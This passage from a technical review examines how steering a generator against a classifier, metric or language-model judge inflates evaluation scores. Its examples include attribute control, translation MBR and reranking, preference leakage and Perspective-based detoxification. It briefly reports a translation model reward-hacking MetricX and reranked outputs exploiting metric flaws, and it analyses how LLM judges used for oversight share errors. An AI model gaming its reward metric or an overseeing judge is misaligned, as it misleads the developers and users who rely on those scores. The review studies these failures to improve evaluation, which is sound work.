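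If distance is the cause, keeping the code close to real ones should help. Bing and Shao added a penalty to the search that grows with the squared distance from the mean. Accuracy rose to 57.4% for GPT-2 and 52.8% for LLaMA, and perplexity fell from about 130 to about 20. This penalty pulls every code towards the mean, which might help for some other reason, but a second penalty that is zero within two standard deviations of the mean also raised accuracy, by about 9 points. Even with a penalty that pulls codes towards the average code for each target label, inversion remained 7 points behind the predicted averages for GPT-2 and 29 points behind for LLaMA.

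They also checked whether the search had stopped too early. With up to 1,000 steps instead of 50, and step sizes from a tenth to ten times the original, accuracy never exceeded 47.0%.

This is the most extreme result in the section. It shows that a steering classifier can reach full confidence while the outputs carry almost none of the attributes. The result has limited reach, though, because the heads never scored any text, so their confidence isn't the kind of control score that papers report. Much of the failure also came from the injector breaking down, which anyone who read a few outputs would have noticed. The texts from Mix and Match are mostly readable, so errors in their scores are harder to spot. PPLM also steers by gradients through internal states, but its fluency safeguards may keep it from failing in the same way.

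### Outside evaluators on broken text

The outside evaluators in these experiments were also flawed. A classifier with only two labels assigns one of them even to a string of repeated words, and that label may happen to match the target.

In one test, Bing and Shao had held back a single combination of attributes from training: negative, male, American food, present tense. With inverted codes, LLaMA's text for this combination averaged 64.2% over five training runs, compared with 41.3% for the 39 other combinations. The benchmark's classifiers apparently gave default answers to broken text. They labelled every output male, most outputs negative and present tense, and only 5% American food, so three of the four defaults matched the target.

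Bing and Shao therefore rely on another split, which holds back half of the combinations. They describe it as free of this artefact, which seems too optimistic. With inverted codes, LLaMA scored 34.5% on the half it had trained on and 50.8% on the other half. It would be odd for a method to do better on combinations it had never seen. The two scores average 42.6%, almost exactly chance, as they would if default answers matched more of the labels in one half than in the other. The averages for GPT-2 and a Qwen model are 44.3% and 43.8%.

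A simpler experiment controlled only the sentiment of Yelp reviews. Text from inverted codes scored 50.0% on one outside classifier and 91.6% on another, even though its perplexity was 432, compared with 17 for text from the code of a real review. Bing and Shao attribute the 91.6% to the second classifier's tendency to label broken text positive. Their breakdown contradicts this, because that classifier was right for 100% of the positive targets and 83% of the negative ones. A classifier that labeled everything positive would score zero on the negative targets and 50% overall.

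More likely, the broken text still contained words that differed between the two targets, and the second classifier responded to them. Results on Amazon product reviews support this explanation. Text from inverted codes there was near chance for topic (20.2%, where guessing gives 16.7%) but scored 72.8% for sentiment. Whether garbled text with positive words counts as a positive review depends on the definition, and the two classifiers in effect use different ones.

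Bing and Shao also had the language model Claude Opus 4.7 judge 20 texts from each method. Unlike the classifiers, it could label a text as expressing no value of an attribute. It rated none of the texts from inverted codes as fluent reviews. Those texts matched an average of 0.8 of three target attributes, fewer than the 1.2 expected from guessing.

### Agreement when no classifier does the steering

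If the gaps come from steering by a classifier, they should disappear when a method doesn't use one. Yu, Yu and Sagae (2021) describe such a method in *Attribute Alignment*. They left GPT-2 unchanged and trained a small network to turn an attribute word, such as "positive", into a signal that GPT-2 attends to as it writes. The network learned by predicting the next word of labelled film reviews, so its training used no classifier scores.

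They graded the texts with two BERT classifiers, one trained on IMDB reviews and the other on the development portion of the dataset that supplied the generator's training reviews. The two gave similar predictions. Training a classifier on text from the same source as the generator's was therefore not enough to produce a noticeable gap in scores, which makes it more plausible that the gaps in the other experiments come from optimising against a classifier. The evidence is thin, though, because the paper gives no figures for the second classifier. The control was also modest, as the IMDB classifier assigned the intended sentiment to 64.5% of texts from the version that went to human raters, against 49.2% for plain GPT-2.

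The human ratings in the same paper have a selection problem that the automatic scores avoid. Yu and colleagues averaged the automatic scores over all 30 texts per opening, but showed people only the text that best matched the attribute. On news topics, GeDi, a rival method that steers with language models trained on each class, scored 91.6% on their topic classifier and their own method scored 64.8%, yet human raters gave the two 4.75 and 4.54 out of 5. The selection may explain why the ratings were so close, since picking the best of 30 texts can make a weak method look almost as good as a strong one. The classifier may also have favoured GeDi, because Yu and colleagues found no other dataset with the same topics and had to train the classifier on more of the same news data.

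### How other papers chose their evaluators

Dathathri and colleagues had both an outside classifier and human annotators grade PPLM's control of sentiment. Plain GPT-2's texts had the intended sentiment 52.2% of the time according to the classifier and 19.3% according to the annotators. Most ordinary text has no strong sentiment, and the annotators could answer "neither", while the classifier could only output positive or negative. With the full PPLM method, the figures rose to 78.8% and 73.7%. The classifier understated the effect of the steering here, since its scores rose by 27 points and the annotators' by 54.

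The same classifier erred badly in the other direction on a rival generator, a version of GPT-2 trained with reinforcement learning to score highly on a reward model of positivity. The classifier labelled 35 of the generator's 45 texts as positive, while the annotators labelled only 6 as positive. The annotators saw each text next to one from PPLM, which may have made mild praise look neutral, but that is very unlikely to explain the whole difference. The classifier made this large error even though it was not used to train the generator.

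Yang and Klein chose a different kind of evaluator for each of FUDGE's tasks. For couplets, the rules that defined success also defined what the steering classifiers learned to predict. FUDGE satisfied the rules 44% of the time and Shakespeare 45%, but Yang and Klein say nobody should take this comparison seriously. The circular score is an appropriate test of whether FUDGE can meet a known target.

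To control topic, FUDGE and PPLM steered text toward a list of words for each topic, such as "Earth" for space. Yang and Klein pointed out that a generator could score well on that list by repeating it, so they built a second list from the word closest in meaning to each original word and counted only words from the second list. FUDGE's texts contained an average of 0.59 of these words, PPLM's 0.48 and plain GPT-2's 0.22. Human raters also put FUDGE ahead of PPLM, judging 74% of FUDGE's texts and 45% of PPLM's to be on topic.

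The second list did detect the kind of cheating it was meant for. A crude baseline that raised the probability of every listed word often just repeated those words, and it scored only 0.14 on the second list, below plain GPT-2. But people judged 49% of its texts to be on topic, compared with 16% for plain GPT-2, so the second list understated the baseline's effect. Mireshghallah and colleagues were less careful on this task. They steered Mix and Match by counting words from FUDGE's topic lists, then reported how often its texts used words from those same lists.

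FUDGE's third task was to make translations from Spanish more formal. One baseline translated normally, then passed the result to a model trained to rewrite text formally. On the outside evaluator, the baseline scored 0.96 for formality and FUDGE scored 0.51. But the rewriting had lost much of the meaning, which even an independent formality classifier can't detect. As a result, the baseline scored 7.9 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, while FUDGE scored 18.0.

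*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) steered a language model with two other language models instead of a classifier. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one on text with the desired attribute and the other on text without it, then shifted the main model's next-token scores by the difference between the two. For toxicity, they trained the pair on comments labelled by people and graded the results with Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier. The circularity favoured one of the baselines, a GPT-2 model trained further on the 2% of web documents that Perspective scored as least toxic. Even so, this baseline produced at least one toxic continuation out of 25 for 36% of prompts, compared with 13% for DExperts.

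For sentiment, the evaluator was a public classifier trained on the same collection of film reviews as the two steering models, so it was an outside evaluator but not a held-out one. The shared data may not have mattered much, because GeDi performed slightly worse when Liu and colleagues retrained it on that collection.

The same classifier had also been used to select the test prompts. "Negative" prompts were those for which it labelled all 25 of GPT-2's continuations as negative, and the paper reports 0% positive continuations for plain GPT-2 on them. Some must have qualified partly by luck, so fresh continuations would probably include a few positive ones. This matters little for DExperts' result of 36% positive continuations, but a weaker variant's 4% may not be a real effect.

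*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used the same classifiers for training and evaluation, Perspective for toxicity and a public film-review classifier for sentiment. The method repeatedly samples texts, sorts them into five groups by score, and trains the generator to write text for a given group. At test time, the generator writes text for the top group. The published tables rank Quark against PPLM, GeDi and DExperts, none of which had been optimised against those classifiers.

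Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their model inherits Perspective's biases, and they ran human comparisons as a check. For sentiment, these comparisons support the ranking. When the task was to turn text positive, people found Quark's text more positive than DExperts' text in 32% of pairs and less positive in 18%.

The support is weaker for toxicity. Perspective rated at least one of 25 continuations toxic for 3.5% of prompts with Quark and 36% with the baseline trained on filtered web text. When people compared the two on the same kind of prompt, they judged each less toxic in 12% of pairs. The human test may have been too coarse to detect a difference. If every continuation were equally likely to be toxic, Perspective's percentages would correspond to about 0.14% and 1.8% of single texts, a difference that pairwise comparisons would rarely reveal. The tie therefore doesn't refute Quark's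 tenfold advantage over this baseline, but the only evidence for that advantage comes from Perspective, the classifier that Quark was trained to score well on.

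## Experiments on whether a different evaluator is independent enough

An outside evaluator helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the steering classifier. Machine translation is a good place to test this because it has many automatic metrics for the same attribute, translation quality, and large collections of human ratings to compare them with. Pombal and colleagues steered translation systems with one metric at a time and scored the results with nine metrics.

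Two of the nine metrics only measure how much a translation overlaps with a reference written by a person. BLEU counts shared word sequences, and chrF counts shared character sequences. The other seven are neural networks trained on human ratings, including COMET, BLEURT, xCOMET, MetricX and CometKiwi, a relative of COMET that needs no reference.

### Choosing the training data with a metric

For the milder intervention, the researchers trained a small language model on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or for their top scores on CometKiwi, MetricX or xCOMET. For English to Chinese, the model trained on each metric's selection scored best on that metric, but by small margins. On xCOMET, the model trained on xCOMET's selection scored 75.3, the other two filtered models scored 74.9 and 74.4, and the random baseline scored 70.2. Filtering with any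 of the three metrics therefore produced most of the gain on xCOMET.

The paper's filtering results for the other language directions do not seem to support its claim that they lead to similar conclusions. From English to German, German to English and Chinese to English, the model trained on data selected by CometKiwi came first in 26 of 27 comparisons, including nearly all of those scored by xCOMET and MetricX. From German to English, filtering with MetricX gave a worse MetricX score than random selection. The simplest explanation is that CometKiwi selected better training data. Filtering may still have caused some interference, but the differences in data quality had a larger effect.

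### Choosing among finished translations

The second intervention is *minimum Bayes risk* (MBR) decoding, which draws n candidate translations of the same text and keeps the one that a metric rates as closest to the others. Each candidate serves as a stand-in reference for the rest:

score(yᵢ) = (1/n) × Σⱼ M(x, yᵢ, yⱼ)

Here x is the source text and M(x, yᵢ, yⱼ) is the metric's score for candidate i when candidate j is the reference. If 15 of 20 candidates translate "bank" as a riverside and five as a lender, a riverside candidate will usually win. The name comes from decision theory. If the pool represents the plausible translations, the winner has the lowest expected loss.

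Pombal and his co-authors drew 20 candidates from a translation model with 7 billion parameters and compared the winning candidates with the output of greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. These are the average scores for English to Chinese.

| How the translation was chosen | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
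| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 38.91 | 39.14 |
| MBR with chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 43.45 | 43.97 |

Choosing by COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points and lowered chrF by 3.48. Without interference, a COMET lead of that size would mean people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX also improved, so checking the result with any of those three would have seemed to confirm the gain. BLEURT fell slightly here but rose in the other three language directions.

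The fall in chrF is not entirely due to COMET. The candidates were random samples, which probably match the reference less well than the greedy translation does. The comparison can't separate the two effects because it has no randomly drawn candidate as a baseline. When the researchers raised the number of candidates to 50, COMET rose to 88.72 and chrF recovered a little, to 40.35. If selection by COMET were the main cause of the loss, stronger selection should have lowered chrF further.

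### Where the scores come apart

Individual translations differ in ways the averages don't show. As a baseline for ordinary improvement, Pombal and his co-authors compared the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter version, both with greedy decoding. COMET and chrF scores moved in the same direction in more than 70% of cases. They then compared COMET-based MBR with greedy decoding on the smaller model. The scores still moved together in about 63% of cases, but in roughly a third COMET rose while chrF fell.

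The direction of the disagreement changed more than its frequency. Under MBR, translations whose chrF stayed the same gained almost 2 COMET points on average.

When BLEURT chose the translations, COMET scores shifted in a similar way, though less strongly. The shift is hard to see in the table because BLEURT-based MBR slightly lowers the average COMET score. But chrF fell by more than 4 points, and translations that lose chrF usually lose COMET too. COMET was therefore higher than the chrF scores would predict, even though it wasn't used to choose the translations. The researchers attribute this to the close relationship between BLEURT and COMET, whose scores for individual translations have a correlation of 0.75. That correlation reflects both shared errors and shared accuracy, so it can't be used in the earlier formula for how much inflation a correlated evaluator misses.

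Alternatively, COMET might be right where it disagrees with chrF, because chrF gives a low score to a good translation that is worded differently from the reference. To test this, the researchers replaced chrF with human ratings from the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) competition and compared two systems' leads over the same four rivals. The system that used COMET-based MBR had a larger lead in COMET than its lead in human ratings would justify, while GPT-4, which did not use COMET, did not. This is better evidence than the chrF comparison, although the two systems differ in much more than how they choose a translation.

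### Correcting the score with MINTADJUST

If steering changes how a metric's scores relate to other scores, a developer could learn the normal relationship first and then use it to replace the distorted score. Pombal and his co-authors built a method on this idea, called MINTADJUST. With COMET as the steering metric, it works as follows:

1. Take translations from a system that no metric steered, and score each one with COMET and with several other metrics.
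2. Train a random forest to predict the COMET score from the other scores.
3. Score each translation from the steered system with the other metrics only.
4. Feed those scores to the forest and use its prediction in place of the real COMET score.

MINTADJUST needs no human ratings and never uses the steered system's own COMET scores, so its output depends only on the other metrics. If all of them overrate the same bad translation, MINTADJUST will too. The researchers acknowledge that these metrics are also biased, and hope that the biases dilute one another when there are enough metrics.

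They tested it on the 2024 competition, where Tower-v2 used COMET-based MBR. The automatic ranking placed Tower-v2 first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not. The measure was soft pairwise accuracy, calculated on pairs of systems that included Tower-v2. For each pair, it compares how confidently the evaluator and the human raters rank one system above the other, and a perfect match scores 1.

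| Evaluator | All rivals | Strongest rivals only |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |

MINTADJUST beat uncorrected COMET by 0.0001 against all rivals and by 0.007 against the strongest ones, both very small leads. A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems' translations reached 0.866, but it was the best of 18 versions scored on the same human ratings, so some of its lead is probably luck. A plain, rescaled average of the same metrics reached 0.846.

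In the table, COMET ranked the system it had steered about as well as xCOMET and MetricX did, so switching to either of them would not have improved the ranking. This result is more useful than the correction itself, but a test with only one steered system and one steering metric can't show how far it generalises.

### Whether the translations really improved

An inflated score can still reflect a real gain. Earlier human evaluations had found that people preferred translations from minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding to greedy ones. Researchers had also assumed that a different metric could evaluate MBR fairly. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested this assumption in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They drew 128 candidate translations per text from Gemini 1.0 Pro and used various metrics to choose among them. People then marked the errors in 400 passages for each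 of six language pairs.

Averaged over 14 language pairs, MBR with MetricX improved scores on the other neural metrics, raising xCOMET from 82.3 to 85.5 and CometKiwi from 76.8 to 79.0, while chrF fell from 57.2 to 50.3. But human raters found that choosing translations by any single metric did not generally improve on greedy decoding, and from Chinese to English they rated the MetricX choices significantly worse. Choosing by the average rank across many metrics did produce better translations.

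In one example of a shared error, a seller in the source text is asked whether an item has shipped and replies "not yet". Both MetricX and xCOMET picked a fluent but wrong translation, in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock, and scored it above the correct greedy translation. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that MBR used to help mainly by making translations more fluent. Current models are already fluent, so that benefit now does less to offset the loss of accuracy. Their study used one rater per translation.

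In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) found large gains from using CometKiwi to pick the best of up to 1,024 candidate translations. Four bilingual annotators rated 50 English-to-Japanese passages for each model size on a 100-point scale.

| Model size | One candidate | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
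| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

Much of this did not show up in BLEU and chrF. Across the well-resourced language pairs, both scores rose until n was about 16 to 32 and then fell slightly, so a developer relying only on them would have stopped increasing n too early.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The single candidate in Tan's experiment was a random sample, which is easier to beat than the greedy translation that Kovacs and his co-authors used. The gains also shrink as the models improve, which fits Kovacs's explanation.

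For Icelandic, however, chrF was right and the neural metrics were wrong. As n grew, all the neural metrics rose, including those not used for selection, while chrF fell for every model except the largest. In one example, a single candidate was garbled Icelandic with a CometKiwi score of 0.30, while the best of 1,024 scored 0.80 but was almost entirely in Chinese. The Chinese is a fairly accurate translation of the English source, which may be why the metrics scored it highly. Training can exploit such flaws too. *Mending the Holes* (2026) documents failures of MetricX that lead to reward hacking when a translation model trains against it.

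Word-overlap metrics such as chrF are more independent of the neural metrics, but they measure translation quality poorly. In the soft pairwise accuracy test, chrF scored 0.596, while the neural metrics scored above 0.81. In Kovacs's Chinese-to-English data, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.04 for chrF and 0.34 for a version of xCOMET. A fall in chrF is a reason to read the translations, but it can't show by itself that they got worse.

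The WMT organisers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2025) that their automatic ranking might favour systems that re-rank candidates, and said that human evaluation would replace it. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports that Shy-hunyuan-MT came first by automatic scores in all but one language pair, but that people rated it considerably below the top systems. This fits the warning, although the drop in rank alone doesn't establish the cause.

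Re-ranking is still in use. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that compares candidates with each other in rounds of voting and reports a much higher correlation with human judgement than standard metric-based selection.

### Language models as judges

Some developers have replaced older metrics with a general-purpose language model. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model, argues that xCOMET and MetricX no longer track human ratings well and uses GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge instead. A stronger judge probably makes fewer errors, but it can still share errors with the classifier used to train the generator.

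Pombal and colleagues repeated their MBR experiment on Chinese-to-English translation with two small language-model judges, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore. InstructScore gives negative scores, and values closer to zero are better.

| How the translation was chosen | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 3.54 | −6.07 | 81.58 | 49.80 |
| MBR with Prometheus 2 | 4.06 | −5.99 | 80.78 | 46.99 |
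| MBR with InstructScore | 3.66 | −4.86 | 81.00 | 47.24 |
| MBR with COMET | 3.58 | −5.83 | 82.32 | 48.87 |

Choosing by either judge's score raised that score the most, slightly raised the other judge's score, and lowered both COMET and chrF. A developer who steered with one judge and checked with the other would have seen a small improvement even though both translation metrics fell.

### Models trained on a judge's own writing

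A language-model judge can also influence a generator by writing its training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the same model then grades the generator's output. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a smaller model, the student, on each set of answers. All three large models then compared the students' answers on two public benchmarks.

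To measure the bias, they took two teachers at a time. Let W be the percentage of comparisons that a student wins when its own teacher judges, and V the percentage when the other teacher judges. The excess for that student is

(W − (W + V)/2) / ((W + V)/2)

and the preference leakage score is the average excess of the two students. If each student won 60% under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the score would be (60 − 50)/50, or 20%.

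| Pair of teachers | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A score of 23.6% would correspond to a student that wins 62% of comparisons under its own teacher and 38% under the other, a gap large enough to reverse a ranking.

The measure detects only differences between two judges, so the near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama don't show that the two are independent. If both had the same biases, they would agree about both students and the score would be zero. The large scores for both pairs that include Gemini are compatible with this explanation. Llama would then be a poor outside judge for a student of GPT-4o, even though the experiment found no leakage between them.

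The bias weakened as the relationship between teacher and judge became more distant. Li and colleagues tested this on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relationship between the data's author and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Author trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Author trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
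| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges in the last row were older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. A less reliable judge's results are closer to chance, which also shrinks the score, so weaker judging may partly explain the low figure.

Copying the judge's writing also caused much more bias than training on its preferences, at least in this experiment. The score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the students first learned from human-written answers and then trained on the judge's choices between pairs of responses. This is the closest set-up to using a reward model, because the judge supplies preferences instead of text.

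Style explains part of the effect. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits. The judges mostly failed to identify their own students' answers, so deliberate favouritism is an unlikely cause. A small BERT classifier identified which of the three students wrote an answer 82% of the time, which confirms that each had learned recognisable habits.

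A smaller test compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones on pairs in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs. GPT-4 wrongly chose that answer 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected it. Rewriting the answers did not reduce the bias here (18.7 points), but adjusting the verdicts with a held-out set cut it to 7.3 points.

### Shared mistakes between models that are not related

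An unrelated judge should avoid most of this leakage, but unrelated models can still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used existing multiple-choice results from two leaderboards, one with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the other with 349 models and about 12,000. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

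On the first leaderboard, the average agreement on wrong answers was 60%, compared with 33% if each choice were random among the three wrong answers. On the second, which mostly has ten options per question, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two people who had never met would agree on them more often than chance.

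Models from the same company agreed more, but on the first leaderboard this added only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered more. When either model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, agreement on errors rose by about 5 points, even between models from different companies.

Kim and colleagues then used one model, the judge, as the answer key for the others. For example, a judge might answer 80% of questions correctly and a weaker model 60%, with the weaker model failing every question the judge fails. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those shared failures, the judge marks 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 72% of the weaker model's answers as correct. In the experiments, judges also overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company. They underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because they sometimes marked correct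 answers as wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had the judges grade written answers, which is closer to how developers use them. They measured the similarity of two models with a score called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability that the two models choose the same option. Expected agreement is the average probability that they would do so if they had the same accuracies but their mistakes were independent. For example, if two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, κ is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

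Nine judges graded the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. The researchers used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to calculate κ, a measure of how similar each model was to each judge. The correlation between a judge's marks and a model's similarity to that judge averaged 0.84. Much of this comes from accuracy, since good models resemble good judges and also deserve higher marks. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

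In one case, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5 7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time.

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with recruiters who favour candidates like themselves. But shared mistakes may be enough to explain it. A judge that gets a question wrong will mark its own wrong answer as correct, and a model that makes the same mistakes will give that answer more often. The study establishes only a correlation, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without changing the model's abilities.

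They also compared 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers. On both benchmarks tested, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. A stronger outside judge makes fewer mistakes, but a strong generator is more likely to share those that remain. None of the generators in these two studies had trained against its judge, so the figures describe shared errors before any steering. A generator optimised against one of these models could produce the shared errors far more often.

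## Human ratings as the check: toxicity and images

If even unrelated models make the same mistakes, a developer who wants an independent check needs human raters. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used several methods to steer a language model away from insults and threats, then had both a classifier and human raters grade the results for toxicity.

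### Detoxification at DeepMind

The classifier was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The DeepMind researchers started with a model of 1.4 billion parameters trained on C4, a large collection of web pages, and tried three kinds of steering:

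- **Filtering the training data.** They removed every document that Perspective scored above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents.
- **Filtering the outputs.** The model wrote up to four continuations and stopped at the first one that a BERT classifier scored below 0.01. If none did, it kept the one with the lowest score.
- **PPLM.** A small toxicity classifier nudged the model's hidden states as it wrote.

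Perspective both filtered the training data and scored the outputs, so the evaluation of training-data filtering is circular. Welbl and colleagues chose BERT for the output filter specifically to avoid using Perspective for both filtering and scoring. The separation is only partial, because BERT and the PPLM classifier were both trained on labelled comments released by Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, so all three classifiers measure roughly the same notion of toxicity.

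The automatic test used 100,000 sentence openings from the web (10,000 for PPLM). For each opening, the model generated 25 continuations of 20 tokens. The table gives the percentage of openings for which Perspective scored at least one continuation above 0.5.

| Steering | Toxic openings | Other openings | No opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 44 | 16 |
| PPLM | 76 | 25 | 5 |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 41 | 17 | 4 |
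| Outputs filtered by BERT | 31 | 5 | 1 |
| All three | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The output filter, which didn't use Perspective, lowered the scores more than the training filter, which did. A large drop therefore doesn't require using the same classifier for filtering and evaluation. But scores this close to zero leave little room for improvement, and the researchers doubted that further reductions would mean anything.

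### Fewer toxic texts, more false alarms

The human study used 300 continuations from each version of the model. At least three raters from a pool of 49 labelled each continuation very toxic, toxic, not toxic or unclear. They also saw the opening but judged only what the continuation added. The continuations were longer than those in the automatic test and ended with a complete sentence, because cutting a text off after 20 tokens can split a harmless word so that its start reads as a swear word.

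By the raters' standards, the steering worked. Human-rated toxicity fell, and versions with lower average Perspective scores generally had lower human scores too.

Human raters and Perspective disagreed much more about the texts that Perspective still scored as toxic. Among continuations scoring above 0.75, people found far fewer toxic ones than the scores implied, and the gap grew as the steering got stronger. After the strongest interventions, most of these texts were false positives. However, the numbers are small, and with all three methods combined, only three of the sampled texts scored 0.75 or more.

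This error runs against the usual inflation. Here the control score is the share of outputs that are harmless, and false alarms make it too low. Part of the explanation may be how Jigsaw scaled the scores. According to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, Jigsaw normalised them on data that was half toxic and half harmless. If a score of 0.75 means 75% on such data, it multiplies the odds of toxicity by three. For a generator whose outputs are toxic 10% of the time, Bayes' rule gives

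odds = 3 × 10/90 = 1/3, or a probability of 25%

If steering cuts the toxic share to 1%, the same score corresponds to only a 3% probability of toxicity. The probability falls because fewer outputs are toxic. The classifier is no worse than before, and the generator need not have exploited it.

Perspective's biases also matter. Among texts it scored above 0.5, the share containing the word "gay" rose from 4.1% for the unsteered model to 30.2% after the strictest training filter. One of the researchers read 50 random continuations and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and the rest unclear.

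The study is less informative about toxic text that Perspective missed. High scores are rare after steering, so the researchers over-sampled them and weighted the ratings to compensate. About 105 of the sampled texts per version, or 35%, came from the lowest quarter of the score range. If one in 50 low-scoring texts were toxic, a sample of that size would contain about two, with a 12% chance of containing none.

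Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective overlooks hate speech that depends on background knowledge, and that it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 but the same insult in English 0.97. Filtering and grading with Perspective would both miss such text, as with the disguised spellings in the earlier example of adversarial Goodhart.

The human ratings also provide a rough test of whether using a classifier for steering makes its scores less reliable for evaluation. The table gives the rank correlation between each classifier's scores and the human ratings.

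| Version of the model | BERT | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Training data filtered by Perspective at 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Outputs filtered by BERT | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Both filters | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Both filters and PPLM | 0.60 | 0.49 |

The second row seems to fit Goodhart's law, but the result of filtering with BERT does not. In the second row, Perspective's correlation with human ratings fell much more than BERT's did. When BERT filtered the outputs, its own correlation should have fallen by the same logic, but it rose slightly while Perspective's fell. Adding PPLM to both filters returned the two correlations to their starting levels, which Goodhart's law doesn't explain either. With 300 texts per version, some of these differences are probably noise.

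### Text that the generator no longer writes well

Neither toxicity scores nor human ratings of a generator's outputs show what it can no longer write. The DeepMind researchers therefore measured *loss*, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. The model trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted web text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data.

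Filtering raised the model's loss more for some groups than for others. Before filtering, the loss was almost the same for sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), but it rose more for the sentences about women. Of the four ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss at first and the largest increase. Loss also rose more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in White-aligned English, which the model had already predicted better. Perspective scores 27.9% of the African-American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the White-aligned tweets, so a filter based on it removes more African-American English.

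When tweets served as the openings, the filtered model produced at least one continuation that Perspective classified as toxic for 22% of tweets in African-American English and 14% of the others. Human raters saw no such gap, giving average toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.02 to continuations of the African-American English tweets and 0.04 to the rest. Each group had only 100 texts, and the standard errors were 0.03 and 0.04, so a modest real difference could still exist.

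Loss can hide damage as well. If an output filter lets every text through with a probability of at least ε, it can raise the loss on a text of n tokens by at most

−(log ε) / n per token

A filter that rejected 99% of texts about female actors would raise the loss on a 100-token text by no more than 0.046 per token, so someone who looked only at the average loss could easily overlook the filter's effect.

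### Perspective's last year

The practice continued after the warning. Hartmann and colleagues found 61 papers that used Perspective to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. They argue that when one tool does both, its errors become invisible in both the filtering and the evaluation.

Another problem with using Perspective for evaluation is that Jigsaw retrained it without version numbers. When researchers rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, the benchmark that Welbl and colleagues used, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, which halved the number of toxic prompts. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on another benchmark. Two control scores from different years may therefore differ even if the generators are equally toxic.

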